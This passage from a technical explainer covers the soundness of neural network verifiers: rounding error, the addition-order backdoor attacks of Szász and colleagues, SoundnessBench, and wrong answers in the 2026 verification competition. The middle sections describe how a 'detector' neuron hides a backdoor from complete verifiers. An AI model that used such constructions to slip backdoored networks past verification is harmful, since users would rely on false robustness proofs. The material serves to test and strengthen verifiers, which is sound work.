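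α,β-CROWN can also run in 64-bit arithmetic, which holds about 16 digits and gives the right sign in the example. Each number takes twice the memory, so the largest batch is about half the size. The arithmetic is slower too. Some data-centre GPUs run 64-bit operations at half the speed of 32-bit ones, but on GPUs designed mainly for graphics they can be dozens of times slower.

Even 64-bit results contain rounding errors, so a rigorous verifier also needs outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Standard GPU routines for matrix products round to the nearest number. A verifier can compensate by subtracting a worst-case error from each lower bound. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, this error is at most about n/2^24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Computing the sum of absolute values takes a second matrix product, which roughly doubles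 the work.

The margin for rounding error can be too large. For 4,096 products whose absolute values add up to 100, it is 0.024 in 32-bit arithmetic, which exceeds the slack in many bounds. In 64-bit arithmetic it is about 5 × 10^-11. A rigorous GPU verifier would therefore probably need both 64-bit numbers and the extra products.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues became the first to exploit numerical error in a complete verifier. They designed a network that caused errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver, and these errors hid a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it fooled MIPVerify, which relies on such a solver, and MN-BaB. It did not fool the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN or GCP-CROWN, which they ran from the α,β-CROWN code. The tests of these two verifiers used branch-and-bound search, so they provide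 little evidence about the mixed-integer stage that α,β-CROWN uses on small networks.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove a statement only about a network with perfect arithmetic. The deployed network rounds after every operation, and the result depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 16,777,216 unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

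Outward rounding doesn't solve this if the verifier follows only one order of addition. If it adds the two 1s first, every step is exact, and it concludes that the sum can only be 16,777,218. A deployed network that starts with the large number outputs 16,777,216, which is outside the verifier's range. Szász and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every standard rounding mode. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

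In 2021, Jia and Rinard had already exploited differences between verification and deployment. According to Szász and colleagues, their attack works only if the two use different numerical precision. The newer attacks can also exploit the order of operations.

Szász and colleagues started with a classifier of handwritten digits for which complete verifiers could prove 97 of 100 images robust. They added a "detector" neuron whose output depends only on how the computer does the arithmetic. One such detector adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it, which gives 512. If the computer adds the large number first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A result of 0 triggers a backdoor that shifts all the output scores by one position, so the network mislabels nearly every image.

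They built two networks that react to precision and three, called Order1 to Order3, that react to the order of addition. Each network labels 98.11% of the test images correctly when its backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. In one GPU setup, Order1 labeled 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. Order2's backdoor activated in only one of eight setups, and Order3's in none.

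The table shows which verifiers detected the backdoors. RefinePoly and RefineZono combine DeepPoly and DeepZ with a mixed-integer solver.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, MN-BaB, MIPVerify | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

β-CROWN declared 97 of the 100 images robust for each network it missed. In the precision test, the 64-bit version did so for a network that mislabels almost everything in 32-bit arithmetic. Using more precision in the verifier than in deployment can therefore hide a problem.

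These networks are extreme cases, and Szász and colleagues acknowledge that their enormous weights are easy to spot, although they suggest spreading the weights over several layers to make them less obvious. In an ordinary network, changing the order of operations usually affects only the last few digits of the output. A user who trusts the network's supplier can allow for this by verifying that f is above, say, 0.001 instead of 0, but a small margin is not enough if the supplier might be malicious.

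Computing exact bounds over every possible order of addition appears to be hard. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard, and they show that obvious choices, such as adding the largest numbers first, can fail to find it. But a sound verifier doesn't need the exact minimum. The worst-case error formula from the previous section holds for any order, so a verifier could apply it at every layer, using the precision of the deployed network. The bounds would be looser, and the verifier would probably return "unknown" for networks with huge weights, which is the right answer for a suspected backdoor.

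As another solution, Szász and colleagues suggest deploying the network in an environment with a fixed order of operations and making the verifier follow the same order, precision and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound.

### Tests with known answers

Bugs are harder to anticipate than rounding errors. A false "verified" answer comes to light only if someone finds a counterexample, and on hard queries often nobody can. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the vision Transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute this, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give this case as a reason for building test queries whose answers are known in advance. (ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the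 2026 version of the benchmark raise a similar concern.)

SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples that are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues, who include α,β-CROWN's lead developer Huan Zhang, construct each one as follows:

1. Generate a random input with a correct label, and choose a hidden counterexample near a corner of the box around it.
2. Train the network to mislabel the hidden point by a small margin.
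3. At the same time, train it to label correctly the points that attacks find elsewhere in the box. The training reuses attack points from the last 300 rounds, because otherwise the network forgets them.
4. Run much stronger attacks, with up to 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and drop the query if any attack finds a counterexample.

The benchmark also includes ordinary queries, so developers can't assume every property is false. The original version has 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. Any "verified" answer on one of those 206 queries reveals a bug.

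| Tool | False "verified" answers | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision Transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | - |
| PyRAT | 0 | - |

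(Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou could run the vision Transformers.)

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. auto_LiRPA treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without a warning when windows overlapped. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

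The pooling bug shows that agreement between verifiers is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs. The other results should also be read carefully, because a tool can pass the test by running out of time. PyRAT produced no false claims, but it also found none of the hidden counterexamples.

The correct answers in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark are known because its networks encode logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas, only half of which can be made true, and turned each into a ReLU network. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

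Such a network can use two small formulas. When p, q and r are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 - p - q - r) is 1 if "p or q or r" is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second formula to exclude them. For x from 0 to 1, x - ReLU(2x - 1) is 0 only at the two endpoints and positive in between, so requiring it to be at most 0 leaves only 0 and 1. A valid counterexample then exists exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true.

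In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 of these queries correctly. The test covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it could not have exposed the pooling bug.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count the incorrect results of every tool in the main track. These include "violated" answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, so the count is not the number of wrong "verified" answers.

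| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classification, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
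| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

Agate, an unfinished tool by David Shriver, received no credit for a violation on any benchmark. A last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples had made them invalid. On sentence classification, Agate received 661 penalties and α,β-CROWN found 662 violations, so most of Agate's "violated" answers there were probably right.

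Ladner and colleagues don't explain what caused the errors of NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN. The totals don't show whether NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on sentence classification were for false proofs or invalid counterexamples, and the same is true of α,β-CROWN's single error. Hidden counterexamples lie very close to the point where the label changes, so rounding could have contributed, but a bug is also possible.

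A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 SoundnessBench queries correctly but scored only 440 points after the penalty. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and none incorrectly, and won the benchmark with 530 points.

If every mistake were caught, guessing would raise a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses were right. But a false "verified" answer is caught only if another tool refutes it. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches around those with the most extreme outputs and answers "verified" if it finds no violation. As its developer states, it never proves that a property holds, yet it received credit for 204 "verified" answers. A tool's clean record in the competition is therefore limited evidence that its proofs are sound.

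### When contradictory answers both count

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by less than a fixed tolerance, because rounding can invalidate a borderline counterexample when the organisers rerun the network. Applying this tolerance to the input region allows counterexamples slightly outside it, so the property being checked is no longer the one specified.

Suppose the constant in the small network is 0.5 instead of 0.6, and x may lie between -1 and 0.49995. The smallest value of f is then 0.00005, so "verified" is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.5 also counts as an allowed input, and f is 0 there, so "violated" is accepted too. Both answers receive full points, even though "violated" is the answer to a query with a slightly larger input range.

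In 2026, the organisers stopped applying a tolerance to the input. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the output.

| Input | Output | Points for "violated" | Can it refute a "verified" answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | meets the conditions exactly | 10 | yes |
| inside the region | misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
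| inside the region | misses by more | -150 | no |
| outside the region | any | -150 | no |

Contradictory answers can both earn points if the output falls in the second row. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It doesn't penalize a tool for small differences in arithmetic, while a "verified" answer loses points only if the counterexample is exact in the reference run. That run also uses floating point, so a borderline case could give a different result on another machine.

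### Checking the bounds and the proofs

Checking a verifier's hidden-layer bounds can reveal bugs without a known counterexample, even when the property being verified is true. In a method Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui published in 2026, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether every value lies within the verifier's computed bounds. For example, the input to the second-layer neuron that receives ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) ranges from 0 to 0.5. If a bug lowered the verifier's upper bound to 0.4, running the network at x = 0.5 would expose the error, because the neuron's input there is 0.5.

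Each sample requires one ordinary run of the network, which takes much less computation than a search. But the test can miss a wrong bound if no sample produces a value outside that bound. Deep in the search tree, samples must also satisfy every split, and such inputs may be hard to find.

A proof that another program can check would give much stronger assurance. At NeurIPS 2025, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer published a method for generating and checking such proofs. For a β-CROWN search, the checker would use the saved splits, slopes and multipliers to confirm that the final subproblems cover the whole region and to recompute their bounds with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic. It would also have to check the hidden-layer bounds, since a mistake there can make the final bound wrong.

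The overhead depends on the size of the tree. With 12,000 slopes per subproblem, as in the earlier memory example, each record takes about 48 KB, so a proof with 250,000 final subproblems would take about 12 GB. Checking needs only one backward pass per final subproblem, while the search may use 50 tuning steps on every subproblem. But exact arithmetic is much slower per operation, so checking could still take longer than the search.

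Such a proof would remove the need to trust the verifier's arithmetic or code, although the checker would have to be correct. The proof would not cover rounding in the deployed network unless the bounds included a margin for it. The competition's organisers say requiring proofs for "verified" answers is a long-term goal.
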